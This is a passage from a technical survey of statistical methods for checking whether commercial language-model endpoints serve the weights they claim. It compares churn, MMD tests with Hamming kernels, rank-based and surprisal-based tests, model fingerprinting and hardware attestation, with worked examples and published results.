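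Rounding that changes scattered answers is not a serious problem for the test of accuracy, because it adds to the churn and the interval widens accordingly. But the interval does not account for a condition that shifts a whole run, such as the change of inference engine that moved one model's GSM8K score by 16.6 points in the study by Pape and colleagues. A single run of the original also cannot show how much of the churn came from compression.

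Kübler and colleagues measured a baseline for Llama-3.1 8B by running the original again, on another engine, on one GPU instead of eight, and on another type of GPU. Churn against the first run was between 1.3% and 2.8%. The FP8 version's churn was 8.7%, at least three times as high, so most of it probably came from the lower precision.

They nevertheless reject churn as a sign of degradation. The FP8 version would count as degraded by the rough 5% threshold they take from *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, although it lost no accuracy. They are right if the claim is only that the model is as capable as the original. But under a distributional standard, the extra churn is evidence of a real difference.

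Kübler and colleagues also argue that churn has no principled null hypothesis, because some churn occurs even when the model is unchanged. The reference variation can provide one, namely that the compressed model differs from the original no more than the original's accepted configurations differ from each other. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes similar work by Blagojevich and Sunderland, which reports the effect of quantization as the churn beyond what engine changes, restarts and batching produce.

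These baselines are for greedy decoding, and sampling raises them considerably. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, and about 20% of results changed each time. With the 4-bit version under greedy decoding, 20.5% changed. Even at a modest temperature, two runs of the original may therefore differ on as many results as the original and a 4-bit copy do under greedy decoding.

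Kübler and colleagues used these runs to shorten the benchmark. On 5,604 of the 12,032 questions, the original was right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Dropping those questions would shorten the test by nearly half and still keep 2,116 of the 2,472 changes in the 4-bit version. The margin for an equivalence test would have to grow in proportion, because the same net loss is a larger share of a shorter test. The shorter test would also miss any damage confined to questions that the original always got right.

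### The scoring rule

The choice of scoring rule can affect a benchmark score more than compression does. Singh's evaluation software includes two rules for finding the final answer in a GSM8K response. On the same 1,000 responses from an uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the stricter rule gave a score of 23.2% and the other gave 56.6%. The model often wrote a dollar sign before the number, and the stricter rule rejected those answers.

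Singh followed this up with 200 GSM8K questions. Switching from the flexible rule to the strict one changed 45.5% of results, all from right to wrong. On the same questions, ten compressed versions of the model differed from the original on 28.7% of results on average. Removing the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, changed 32%. On 400 MMLU questions, removing the template raised the score by 4.5 points and changed 21% of results, compared with 19.9% for compression. These results come from one small model, so the percentages may not hold for others.

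Scoring both models with the same rule removes much of the problem, but not all of it. If compression made this model stop writing the dollar sign, its score under the strict rule could rise by dozens of points without it solving any more problems, and the rise could hide a loss of ability. The tester should therefore choose the scoring rule and the margin before seeing any results, and read a sample of the answers that the rule rejects.

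### Equal accuracy and different answers

Even with a fair scoring rule, the test does not count a change from one wrong answer to another. When Singh compared the GPTQ and AWQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, their final answers differed on 28.7% of questions. Only one version was right on 17.7% of questions, and both were wrong in different ways on the other 11%. Such differences could matter to a customer whose software catches the original model's usual mistakes.

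The sample sizes also apply only to answers that are either right or wrong. For summaries, translations or essays, which get a graded score, the formula must use the variance of the difference between the two models' scores instead of the churn. Singh gives the mathematics but has no measurements of that variance. The audit therefore could not assess the AWQ paper's claim, which concerned a graded score for image captions.

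Some evidence suggests that open-ended answers can get worse while accuracy holds steady. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* tested compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. Models with many flips gave significantly worse answers than their originals, even when their benchmark accuracy was similar. Eighty conversations and one automated judge are not enough to establish the size of the loss, but an equivalence test on multiple-choice questions would not measure this loss at all.

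## Llama endpoints tested against Meta's published weights

Customers who rent a model rarely see its token probabilities, so they usually cannot calculate the overlaps and divergences that developers use for quantized models. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the reference model and compare its responses with the provider's. Gao and colleagues designed a test for this, called Model Equality Testing, and in the summer of 2024 applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider.

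The auditor chooses a prompt distribution $\pi$ and collects the same number of responses from the reference and the endpoint. If $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ is the endpoint's probability, the hypotheses are:

$$H_0:\ \pi(x)P(y\mid x)=\pi(x)Q(y\mid x)\ \text{ for all } x,y$$
$$H_1:\ \pi(x)P(y\mid x)\neq\pi(x)Q(y\mid x)\ \text{ for some } x,y$$

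This is a difference test. If the auditor never uses a prompt, $\pi(x)$ is zero for that prompt and both sides are equal, no matter how differently the two models would answer it.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The test measures distance by the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares the similarity of responses within each sample with their similarity across the two samples. A function called a *kernel*, written $k$, scores how similar two responses to the same prompt are. If $y$ and $y'$ are responses from the reference and $z$ and $z'$ are responses from the endpoint, then

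$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

When the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

Gao and colleagues got the best results with the *Hamming kernel*, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Suppose the auditor asks each model three times to name a sea mammal, and every word is one token.

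| Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| a blue whale | the blue whale |
| a grey whale | the blue dolphin |
| a grey seal | the grey dolphin |

The three pairs of reference responses match at 2, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 5/3. The endpoint's three pairs have the same average. The nine pairs that take one response from each column match at 6 positions in total, an average of 6/9. The estimated MMD is therefore 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 6/9 = 2.

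To find out whether 2 is unusually large, the auditor can use a permutation test. If the endpoint serves the reference model, it makes no difference which response came from which source, so the auditor divides the six responses into two groups of three in all ten possible ways and calculates the MMD for each. The true division gives 2, the next highest gives 1.44, and seven of the ten give negative values. The p-value is the share of divisions with an MMD at least as large as the true one, in this case one in ten, or 0.1.

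With ten divisions the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1, so three responses from each source can never show a difference at the 5% level. Four from each source allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as 0.03. A real audit has too many divisions to try them all, so the software samples them at random. An auditor who can easily run the reference many times can instead draw many pairs of samples from the reference alone and record how large the MMD gets by chance. Gao and colleagues used this method for most of their results and found that permutation gave similar power.

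### Which differences the kernel counts

The kernel determines what the test can detect. One simple kernel scores 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise. Given enough data, it can detect any difference between two distributions, a property statisticians call universality. But no two of the six responses above are identical, so every score is zero, every division gives an MMD of zero, and the p-value is 1.

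Long responses rarely repeat, so the same thing happens in practice. With ten responses per prompt from Llama-3 8B on Wikipedia text, this kernel detected a 4-bit version of the model 5% of the time, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel. Its detection rate rose to 77% on programming problems, presumably because models write the same short piece of code more often than the same paragraph.

The Hamming kernel counts partial matches, which is why it works on small samples, but it isn't universal. It compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "blue whale" half the time and "grey seal" the other half, while another answers "blue seal" half the time and "grey whale" the other half. The two models never give the same answer, so the total variation distance between them is 1. But each word appears at each position equally often in both models, so the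 Hamming MMD is zero and can't reveal the difference with any amount of data.

The kernel can also exaggerate a trivial difference. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service with the same model on their own hardware, and the Hamming test flagged the service in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each response, which moved every later character by one position. Once they put the space back, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

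An auditor who cares only about correctness could use a kernel that checks whether each answer is right, so the test would detect only changes in accuracy. An auditor could also compare responses by meaning. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They calculate the similarity of pairs within the original sample and of pairs across the two samples, then use a permutation test to check whether the two sets differ.

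Rauba and colleagues give the example of two medical answers with the same meaning, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The Hamming kernel, which compares words position by position, would find no matches. A test on meaning therefore suits a customer who doesn't mind rewording. But it depends on the embedding, which may hardly change when a response gives the wrong dose of a drug. Rauba and colleagues note that a pass means only that the test detected no shift in meaning under the chosen measure, and that the full distributions may still differ.

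### Power against known substitutes

Before auditing any providers, Gao and colleagues tried the test on their own substitutes. The references were five models at 32-bit precision. The substitutes were versions of these models at lower precision or with a watermark, a slight bias towards certain tokens that lets a provider recognise its own text. Each model was given 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and continued each one for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. Gao and colleagues collected an average of ten responses per prompt, or 250 from each model, and set the false-alarm rate at 5%.

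The median power across five models was 77.4%, but power varied widely between models. The table gives the results for three Llama models, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B. The median does not include Gemma-2 9B.

| Reference | Power against 4-bit version (%) | Against 8-bit version (%) | Against watermark (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93 | 79 | 100 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100 | 8 | 62 | 5 |
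| Llama-3.1 70B | 100 | 100 | 54 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 30 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12 | 6 | 43 | 6 |

The test flagged the 8-bit Gemma no more often than it flagged the genuine model. Its high power against the 4-bit Llama models is also less impressive because the 4-bit versions of both 8-billion-parameter models scored 0% on 20 programming problems, and one of them wrote nonsense. The 4-bit Llama-3.1 8B that Kübler and colleagues tested lost less than two points of accuracy, and a version like that would be much harder to detect.

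The Hamming test also had low power against 16-bit versions. Given enough samples, tests that count exact repeats could detect these versions every time, but the Hamming test improved only slowly as the sample grew. Gao and colleagues conclude that 16-bit and 32-bit models differ in ways that the Hamming kernel doesn't capture. This weakness may not matter to the many customers who would accept 16-bit weights as the genuine model, but it confirms that the test's blind spot exists for real models as well as invented ones.

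Fine-tuning was easier to detect. The test identified a Llama-3 8B fine-tuned for one pass over 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text.

The test also detected every replacement of a model by one from a different family. For these comparisons, Gao and colleagues counted matching characters instead of tokens, because different families split text into tokens differently and commercial services often return only text. Detection was less reliable within the Llama family. A provider that saved money by serving Llama-3.1 8B to customers paying for Llama-3.1 70B would have escaped detection in nearly half of these tests.

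Comparing characters reduced the test's power from 93% to 38% against the 4-bit Llama-3 8B, and from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit version. Using fifty responses per prompt instead of ten raised power to 100% and 96%, respectively.

### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues audited nine providers and accepted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of each model as the reference. An endpoint failed a test only if it differed from both versions at the 1% level. An endpoint that matches either version therefore has at most a 1% chance of failing by accident, although this rule reduces the test's power somewhat. Gao and colleagues repeated each test on ten samples and flagged the endpoint if at least half of the repeats failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

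The three researchers flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: four from Amazon Bedrock, four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. All the endpoints from Azure, Together, Deepinfra, Replicate and Anyscale passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together. The paper discloses this and states that the team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

One of the eleven, Amazon's Llama-3 70B endpoint, is doubtful. It failed 58% of repeats in the combined results but only 32% in the Wikipedia test on which its combined result was based. The combined results use a stricter threshold for each test, which should have lowered the failure rate. Replicate's endpoint for the same model passed with a combined failure rate of 48%.

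When the test flags an endpoint, it does not identify what the provider changed. The three published continuations of one Wikipedia snippet from Perplexity's endpoint all named the same publisher and year, which suggests a less varied distribution than the reference's. A lower temperature could cause this. In simulations that used the correct weights, the test detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 every time.

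The MMD also estimates how far apart two models are. On Wikipedia text, the distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the 32-bit reference was 0.03, on a scale where identical responses have a similarity of 1. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was also 0.03 from the reference, and OLMo 7B was 0.04. Gao and colleagues report that some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

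### Code and instructions instead of Wikipedia

For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Gao and colleagues also used 20 programming problems from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 20 instructions from UltraChat, a set of chatbot conversations. The test flagged 3 of 16 endpoints as different from Meta's weights on Wikipedia prompts, 5 of 15 on coding prompts, and 5 of 15 on instruction prompts. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B failed 4% of repeated tests on Wikipedia prompts but all of them on HumanEval.

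They suggest that tasks requiring more knowledge are more sensitive to changes such as quantization. But the comparison can't separate this effect from response length, since the coding and instruction responses ran to 250 tokens and the Wikipedia ones to only 50.

In simulations with Llama-3 8B, all using 50-token responses, the type of task had no consistent effect on the test's power, but the language had a large one. The power to detect the 4-bit version was 49% on English Wikipedia text and 100% on French or Spanish. For the 8-bit version, it was 11% on English and again 100% on French and Spanish, so a customer who serves French readers would learn little from an audit in English.

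### Distance and accuracy

HumanEval problems have answers that software can check, so Gao and colleagues could compare each version's accuracy with its distance from the others. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 8B, and its middle column is the share of HumanEval tests in which the version differed significantly from both references.

| Version | Tests failed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
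| 32-bit reference | 10 | 67 |
| 16-bit reference | 2 | 39 |
| 8-bit | 45 | 53 |
| 4-bit | 100 | 0 |
| Azure | 29 | 72 |
| Together | 27 | 66 |
| Deepinfra | 19 | 64 |
| Fireworks | 100 | 68 |
| Amazon | 100 | 52 |
| Groq | 98 | 26 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 6 |

Pairs of versions that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relation was moderate (R² = 0.392). A linear fit on distance left about 61% of the variation in accuracy differences unexplained. Fireworks' endpoint failed every test but was as accurate as the 32-bit reference. The 4-bit version and Perplexity's endpoint both scored below 10% but were far apart, because one wrote nonsense and the other wrote incorrect code. A large distance is a good reason to read some of the responses, as Gao and colleagues recommend, but it isn't evidence that they are worse.

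The two references are a bigger problem for the audit, because their accuracies are 28 points apart. Rounding is an unlikely cause, since the 8-bit version scored 53%. Gao and colleagues generated their local samples with two software libraries, and differences between the libraries could explain the gap, as differences between inference engines did in Pape and colleagues' comparison. Whatever the cause, the audit would accept an endpoint that matched either reference. The 32-bit reference also failed 10% of its own tests, although the rule should have limited that rate to 1%.

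### What a pass established

An endpoint that passed showed no detectable difference from at least one of the two references in how often each character appeared at each position, on at most 65 prompts at temperature 1. This does not show that the endpoint is equivalent to the reference, because the audit did not set an equivalence margin or test whether the distance was below it.

In simulations of the full audit, the test flagged the 4-bit versions of all four Llama models every time, and the 8-bit versions of the two 70-billion-parameter models at least 92% of the time. It flagged the 8-bit Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time and never flagged the 8-bit Llama-3 8B. A pass on either 8B model is therefore almost no evidence against 8-bit quantization. All of Together's endpoints passed, although the company had publicly said that it quantized models.

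A pass also applies only to the service at the time of sampling. By October 2024, Together had changed the template it put around prompts to Llama-3.1 models, a change that can alter the responses.

### One response per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times is conspicuous, and a dishonest provider could route such requests to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues designed the *rank-based uniformity test* to avoid this. It sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and can use ordinary user requests:

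1. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one response from the endpoint and generates 100 from the reference.
2. The auditor scores every response with the reference model. At each position, the model lists all tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks in these lists, so a response made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
3. The auditor calculates what share of the 100 reference scores are below the endpoint's score, breaking ties at random.
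4. A statistical test checks whether the resulting 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint serves the reference model, its response is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other scores. At a lower temperature, the endpoint would choose top-ranked tokens more often, so the shares would cluster near zero. The test measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

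$$W=\frac{1}{12n}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(u_j-\frac{j-0.5}{n}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the shares in ascending order. With four prompts, evenly spaced shares of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.02, the lowest possible value. Shares of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 give 0.61.

This test, too, can miss differences between models. It reduces each response to a single number, so it can't distinguish two quite different responses with the same score. It also pools the prompts, so if a substitute's scores were too low on half of them and too high on the other half, the shares could still be evenly spread overall.

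Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the Hamming test, using 100 calls to the endpoint for each. They sent a varying share of the requests to a quantized substitute and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0% to 100%. A test that flagged the endpoint no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
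| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test was better than the Hamming test at detecting all three 4-bit models, but neither test was good at detecting the 8-bit ones. The comparison somewhat favours the rank-based test, which used 10,000 responses from the reference model, while the Hamming test used 100. The extra responses can't fully explain the difference, though, because a simpler test on the same scores did worse than the rank-based test on all six substitutes.

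Hidden system prompts that encouraged the model to break its safety rules were much easier to detect. The rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on these, and the Hamming test between 0.75 and 0.82.

Coding prompts, which had exposed more endpoints in the 2024 audit, made detection harder here. The rank-based test's score for the 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.392 on ordinary conversations to 0.136 on code, and it also fell for the other two 4-bit models. No type of prompt seems best for every model and test, so an auditor has good reason to use the customer's own prompts.

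On commercial services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both flagged two endpoints for Llama-3.2 3B in at least 94% of trials. The exception was the Mistral endpoint with the missing space, which the rank-based test flagged in only 19% of trials.

The rank-based test requires the reference model's weights, so it can't check a closed model. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tried it against a provider that knows the method and sends another model only the prompts least likely to reveal the substitution.

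### Objections to testing from text alone

Cai, Shi and colleagues argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". They say that tests on text need too many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that methods using token probabilities fail because of ordinary variation in inference. They found that providers could evade detection by quantizing the model, by using a different model for randomly chosen requests, or by treating benchmark questions differently from ordinary ones.

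The results above support the objection about subtle changes, particularly for small models. Both tests had little or no power against most 8-bit versions of models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

A provider can escape the Hamming test even more effectively by substituting only some requests. Total variation distance is proportional to the share of requests diverted, but the MMD is a squared distance, so it is proportional to the square of that share. If a provider diverts one request in ten, the MMD is a hundredth of its value under full substitution. Chance variation in the estimate shrinks only in proportion to the sample size, so the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many responses to detect the change. An audit that took 250 responses would then need about 25,000.

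Honest copies of a model can also differ enough to cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues moved the reference from one type of GPU to another, the Hamming test flagged it in 8% to 14% of trials, depending on the model, and the rank-based test in 6% to 9%, although both should have stayed at 5%. Allowing for this variation reduces the tests' power. In *API-TAIL*, versions of both tests calibrated to many honest settings had no power against 10% substitution with 200 requests.

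The Hamming test reliably detected models from other families and large changes of temperature, so "fundamentally unreliable" goes too far as a description of every test on text. Later methods may do better on the substitutions that save providers the most money. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, chosen because the reference model answers them consistently and, where useful, because a cheaper model answers them differently. It detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints, though with so few endpoints the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. The method is designed to identify a model, so a pass would not show that the rest of its output distribution matches.

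### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues look to hardware for a stronger guarantee. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect or alter. When it loads the weights and the serving software, the hardware computes a hash of them, a short code that would change if any part of them changed. It then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the published weights and approved software. This process is called *attestation*.

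If the protected environment also signs every response, the provider cannot secretly divert even one request in ten. The check does not depend on a choice of prompts or kernel and works equally well for small and large changes.

Attestation requires the provider to install suitable hardware, accept any loss of speed and let someone examine the serving software. Without that examination, the customer won't know what the hash stands for. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the trade-offs between security, performance and adoption. A provider that profits from secret substitution has no reason to volunteer, so customers would have to make attestation a condition of buying. They would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

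Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but they are far too slow for language models. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3 8B.

Like DiFR, attestation can only confirm which model a provider is running. A customer who wants to know whether an 8-bit version of Llama is an acceptable substitute for the original still has to compare the two models' outputs.

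## Honest providers that serve the same model differently

The audit of Llama endpoints accepted two versions of each reference model, which differed in numerical precision. Honest providers also use different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, and exclude different numbers of unlikely tokens, usually without documenting these settings.

In the dolphin example, an honest provider that ran the reference at a temperature of 0.5 would return "dolphin" 78% of the time instead of 60%. The total variation distance between this provider's distribution and the reference at temperature 1 would be 0.18, compared with 0.1 for the substitute. A test sensitive enough to detect the substitute would probably flag the honest provider too.

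In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a test of this kind for relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The auditor asks the relay five questions, 50 times each. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, such as letters or colours. A statistical test compares the relay's answers to each question with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct.

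But the stored answers come from a single configuration. When the researchers changed only the configuration, the test sometimes flagged the endpoint, and for some models a minor change was enough. They acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish a different model from the same model served differently.

### The price of a longer list

A composite null hypothesis covers every configuration on an accepted list, and the auditor flags a provider only if its responses are implausible under all of them. A longer list reduces the test's power, because a dishonest provider has to resemble only one of the accepted configurations to pass.

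Suppose an auditor calls an endpoint 100 times and counts how often it answers "dolphin". If the auditor accepts only the reference model at temperature 1, whose count averages 60, flagging any count of 51 or less gives a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The substitute's count averages 50, so this rule catches it 62% of the time. If the auditor also accepts the reference at temperature 1.5, where it answers "dolphin" 52% of the time, keeping false alarms at 5% means flagging only counts of 43 or less. That rule catches the substitute 10% of the time.

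A better choice of statistic can recover some of that power. At a temperature of 1.5, the reference answers "shark" 16% of the time and the substitute 10%, a difference that counting only "dolphin" answers ignores. The auditor needs a statistic that changes little between accepted configurations but a lot when another model answers.

### How API-TAIL scores a batch of responses

*API-TAIL*, which researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, aims to distinguish providers that change sampling settings from those that divert some requests to another model. The researchers reason that a new temperature or penalty shifts all of a provider's responses together, whereas diverting requests adds individual responses that look unusual at any temperature. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model but sends each prompt only once.

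1. The auditor runs each response through the claimed model and gives it a score. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The score measures how far the response's total surprisal exceeds what the model's own sampling would produce on average:

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here $s_t(T)$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$ when the model runs at temperature $T$, and $H_t(T)$ and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that position.

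2. The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero.
3. At that temperature, the auditor counts the responses that score above 3.
4. For each accepted configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the count that at most 5% of them exceed. The largest of these counts is the threshold, and the auditor flags any endpoint that exceeds it.

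Suppose a response names ten animals, and at each position the claimed model gives "dolphin", "whale" and "shark" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, with a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 0.32. A response with six dolphins, three whales and one shark scores zero. A response with two dolphins, three whales and five sharks has a total surprisal of 16.1, which is 7.2 more than expected. Dividing by 1.78, the standard deviation for ten tokens, gives a score of 4.0, so the auditor would count it as unusual.

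An honest provider's responses would name more sharks at a temperature of 1.5. If the auditor assumed a temperature of 1, those responses would score 0.67 on average. Fitting the temperature brings the average back to zero. It also lowers the score of the five-shark response to just under 3, so the auditor would no longer count it.

The method's power depends on the fitting step. Without it, the threshold had to cover every accepted temperature at once, and the power to detect 10% substitution fell to zero in three of the four conditions tested. Fitting the temperature by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method, also reduced power in one condition. It chose almost the same temperatures, but some accepted configurations then produced more high scores, which raised the threshold from 5 to 10 responses in 200 and lowered power from 69% to 6%.

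### Tests on real endpoints

The four conditions combined two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with two kinds of request. Short requests used a temperature of 0.5 and allowed up to 30 tokens. Default requests used the provider's own sampling settings and allowed up to 400 tokens. For each condition, the researchers accepted 16 to 19 configurations, including several temperatures and truncation settings, a default system prompt, five penalty settings, and versions with 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

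The researchers tested 26 honest endpoints, 17 for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%, below the 10% limit they had set. They could not inspect the weights, so they classified endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short check that the temperature setting worked. The result is still good evidence that the list covers ordinary practice, because the auditor did not know how these providers had configured their models.

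To measure power, the researchers mixed real responses from cheaper or older models into responses from the genuine model. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, about 20 responses come from the substitute. Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and condition. The table shows the percentage of audits that flagged the endpoint at different substitution rates for seven of these combinations.

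| Substitute | Requests | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted | 10% diverted, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for Qwen | Short | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B for Gemma | Short | 29 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for Qwen | Short | 23 | 73 | 98 | 96 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party provider | Short | 9 | 33 | 73 | 62 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party provider | Default | 19 | 69 | 98 | 93 |
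| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Short | 11 | 42 | 78 | 71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | Default | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the claimed model and the hardest substitute to detect. A provider that diverted 10% of short requests to the third-party version would pass two out of three audits.

In the last row, the test never detected 10% substitution by the same release when the responses came from the developer's own platform under default settings, even with twice as many requests. The third-party version was easy enough to detect, so the failure probably comes from how the developer serves the model. One possible but untested explanation is that the developer's default settings exclude unlikely tokens. The test counts only responses that are too surprising, so it could miss a substitute that keeps to likely tokens.

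On short requests, the Hamming and rank-based tests had no power against 10% substitution when calibrated to the same list. The Hamming test used only two responses per prompt in this comparison, but it also detected nothing in a separate check with ten responses per prompt and up to 25% substitution.

TokenRhythm's researchers designed the comparison and adapted the earlier tests themselves. Neither earlier test has a step for fitting the temperature, and without that step API-TAIL also had no power on short Qwen requests. The comparison therefore shows that the earlier tests don't work with a long list as they stand, but generating the reference responses at a fitted temperature might repair them.

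### Tests that identify the model

Other auditors try to identify the model that is answering. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, which asks an endpoint for random digits or coin flips. Language models are poor at producing random sequences, and each model's output has its own patterns. A classifier learns these patterns from labelled examples and flags any response that looks unlike the claimed model's.

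The share of marked responses also gives an estimate of how many requests the provider diverts. If the classifier marks a share $a$ of genuine responses, a share $q$ of the substitute's and a share $f$ of the endpoint's, the estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

For example, if a test flags 2% of the genuine model's responses, 62% of the substitute's and 20% of the endpoint's, the provider is sending about 30% of requests to the substitute.

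The number of requests an audit needs depends on how often the genuine model produces marked responses. If it almost never does, a single marked response is strong evidence of a substitute, and the number of requests needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. If a provider diverts 10% of requests to a substitute that produces marked responses half the time, 60 requests give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the genuine model often produces them too, the auditor has to detect a small rise in a noisy count, and the number of requests needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for the Hamming test.

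With 80 requests, IRIS detected 30% substitution between commercial models 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. The 85% covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that had already proved easy enough to tell apart. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models, which are likely substitutes in practice.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses even shorter responses, asking in four languages for one-word answers such as a random number or a favourite colour. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Across 165 models, at one threshold, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors.

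Honest differences in how providers serve a model can also make it hard to distinguish from another model. Bruckner measured the distance between sets of answers on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.227 between two providers serving the same model, and 0.463 between different models. Ten of the 34 provider pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The distance between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service was 0.392. Bruckner does not treat these gaps as proof of fraud, since updated weights, approved quantization or caching could explain them.

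IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in quantization and kernels. They exclude temperature changes from the audit because a provider that charges by the token doesn't profit from them. In effect, they have a list of accepted configurations, which differs from the list in *API-TAIL* because *API-TAIL* accepts some quantized weights.

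Like KBF, both methods can identify a model but cannot establish equivalence. The numbers a model favours may indicate where its weights came from, but they are little evidence of how it writes code or which requests it refuses.

### Rewordings as part of the null

The accepted list can include prompts as well as server settings. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked a Llama-3 8B model whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great, allowing only yes or no as an answer. The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time when the question called him "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when it called him "R.A. Fisher". One statement of the second question in the paper also ends with "a great man" instead of "great", so the punctuation may not account for the whole shift. With enough samples, an ordinary difference test will always detect a gap of this size,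 although most users would consider the questions the same.

Their solution is to let the user write a set of rewordings that count as the same question. The tester samples some of them, estimates the share of "yes" answers for each, and does the same for the new question. The test statistic is the smallest gap between the new question and any of the rewordings:

$$T=\min_j |\hat p_j-\hat p'|$$

In one run, the tester sampled 26 rewordings and rejected equivalence only if the nearest was more than 8.5 percentage points away. This greatly reduced the rejections caused by punctuation. The test still detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with enough samples, the change to "geneticist".

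This again lowers the test's power, because with a fixed number of answers per question, each additional rewording makes a close match by chance more likely. The method is also expensive. The experiment took more than 20 million calls, about 100 hours on one GPU and $200, for a single yes-or-no question. The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the rewordings' "yes" rates are spread evenly over a range, which they were not in the experiment.

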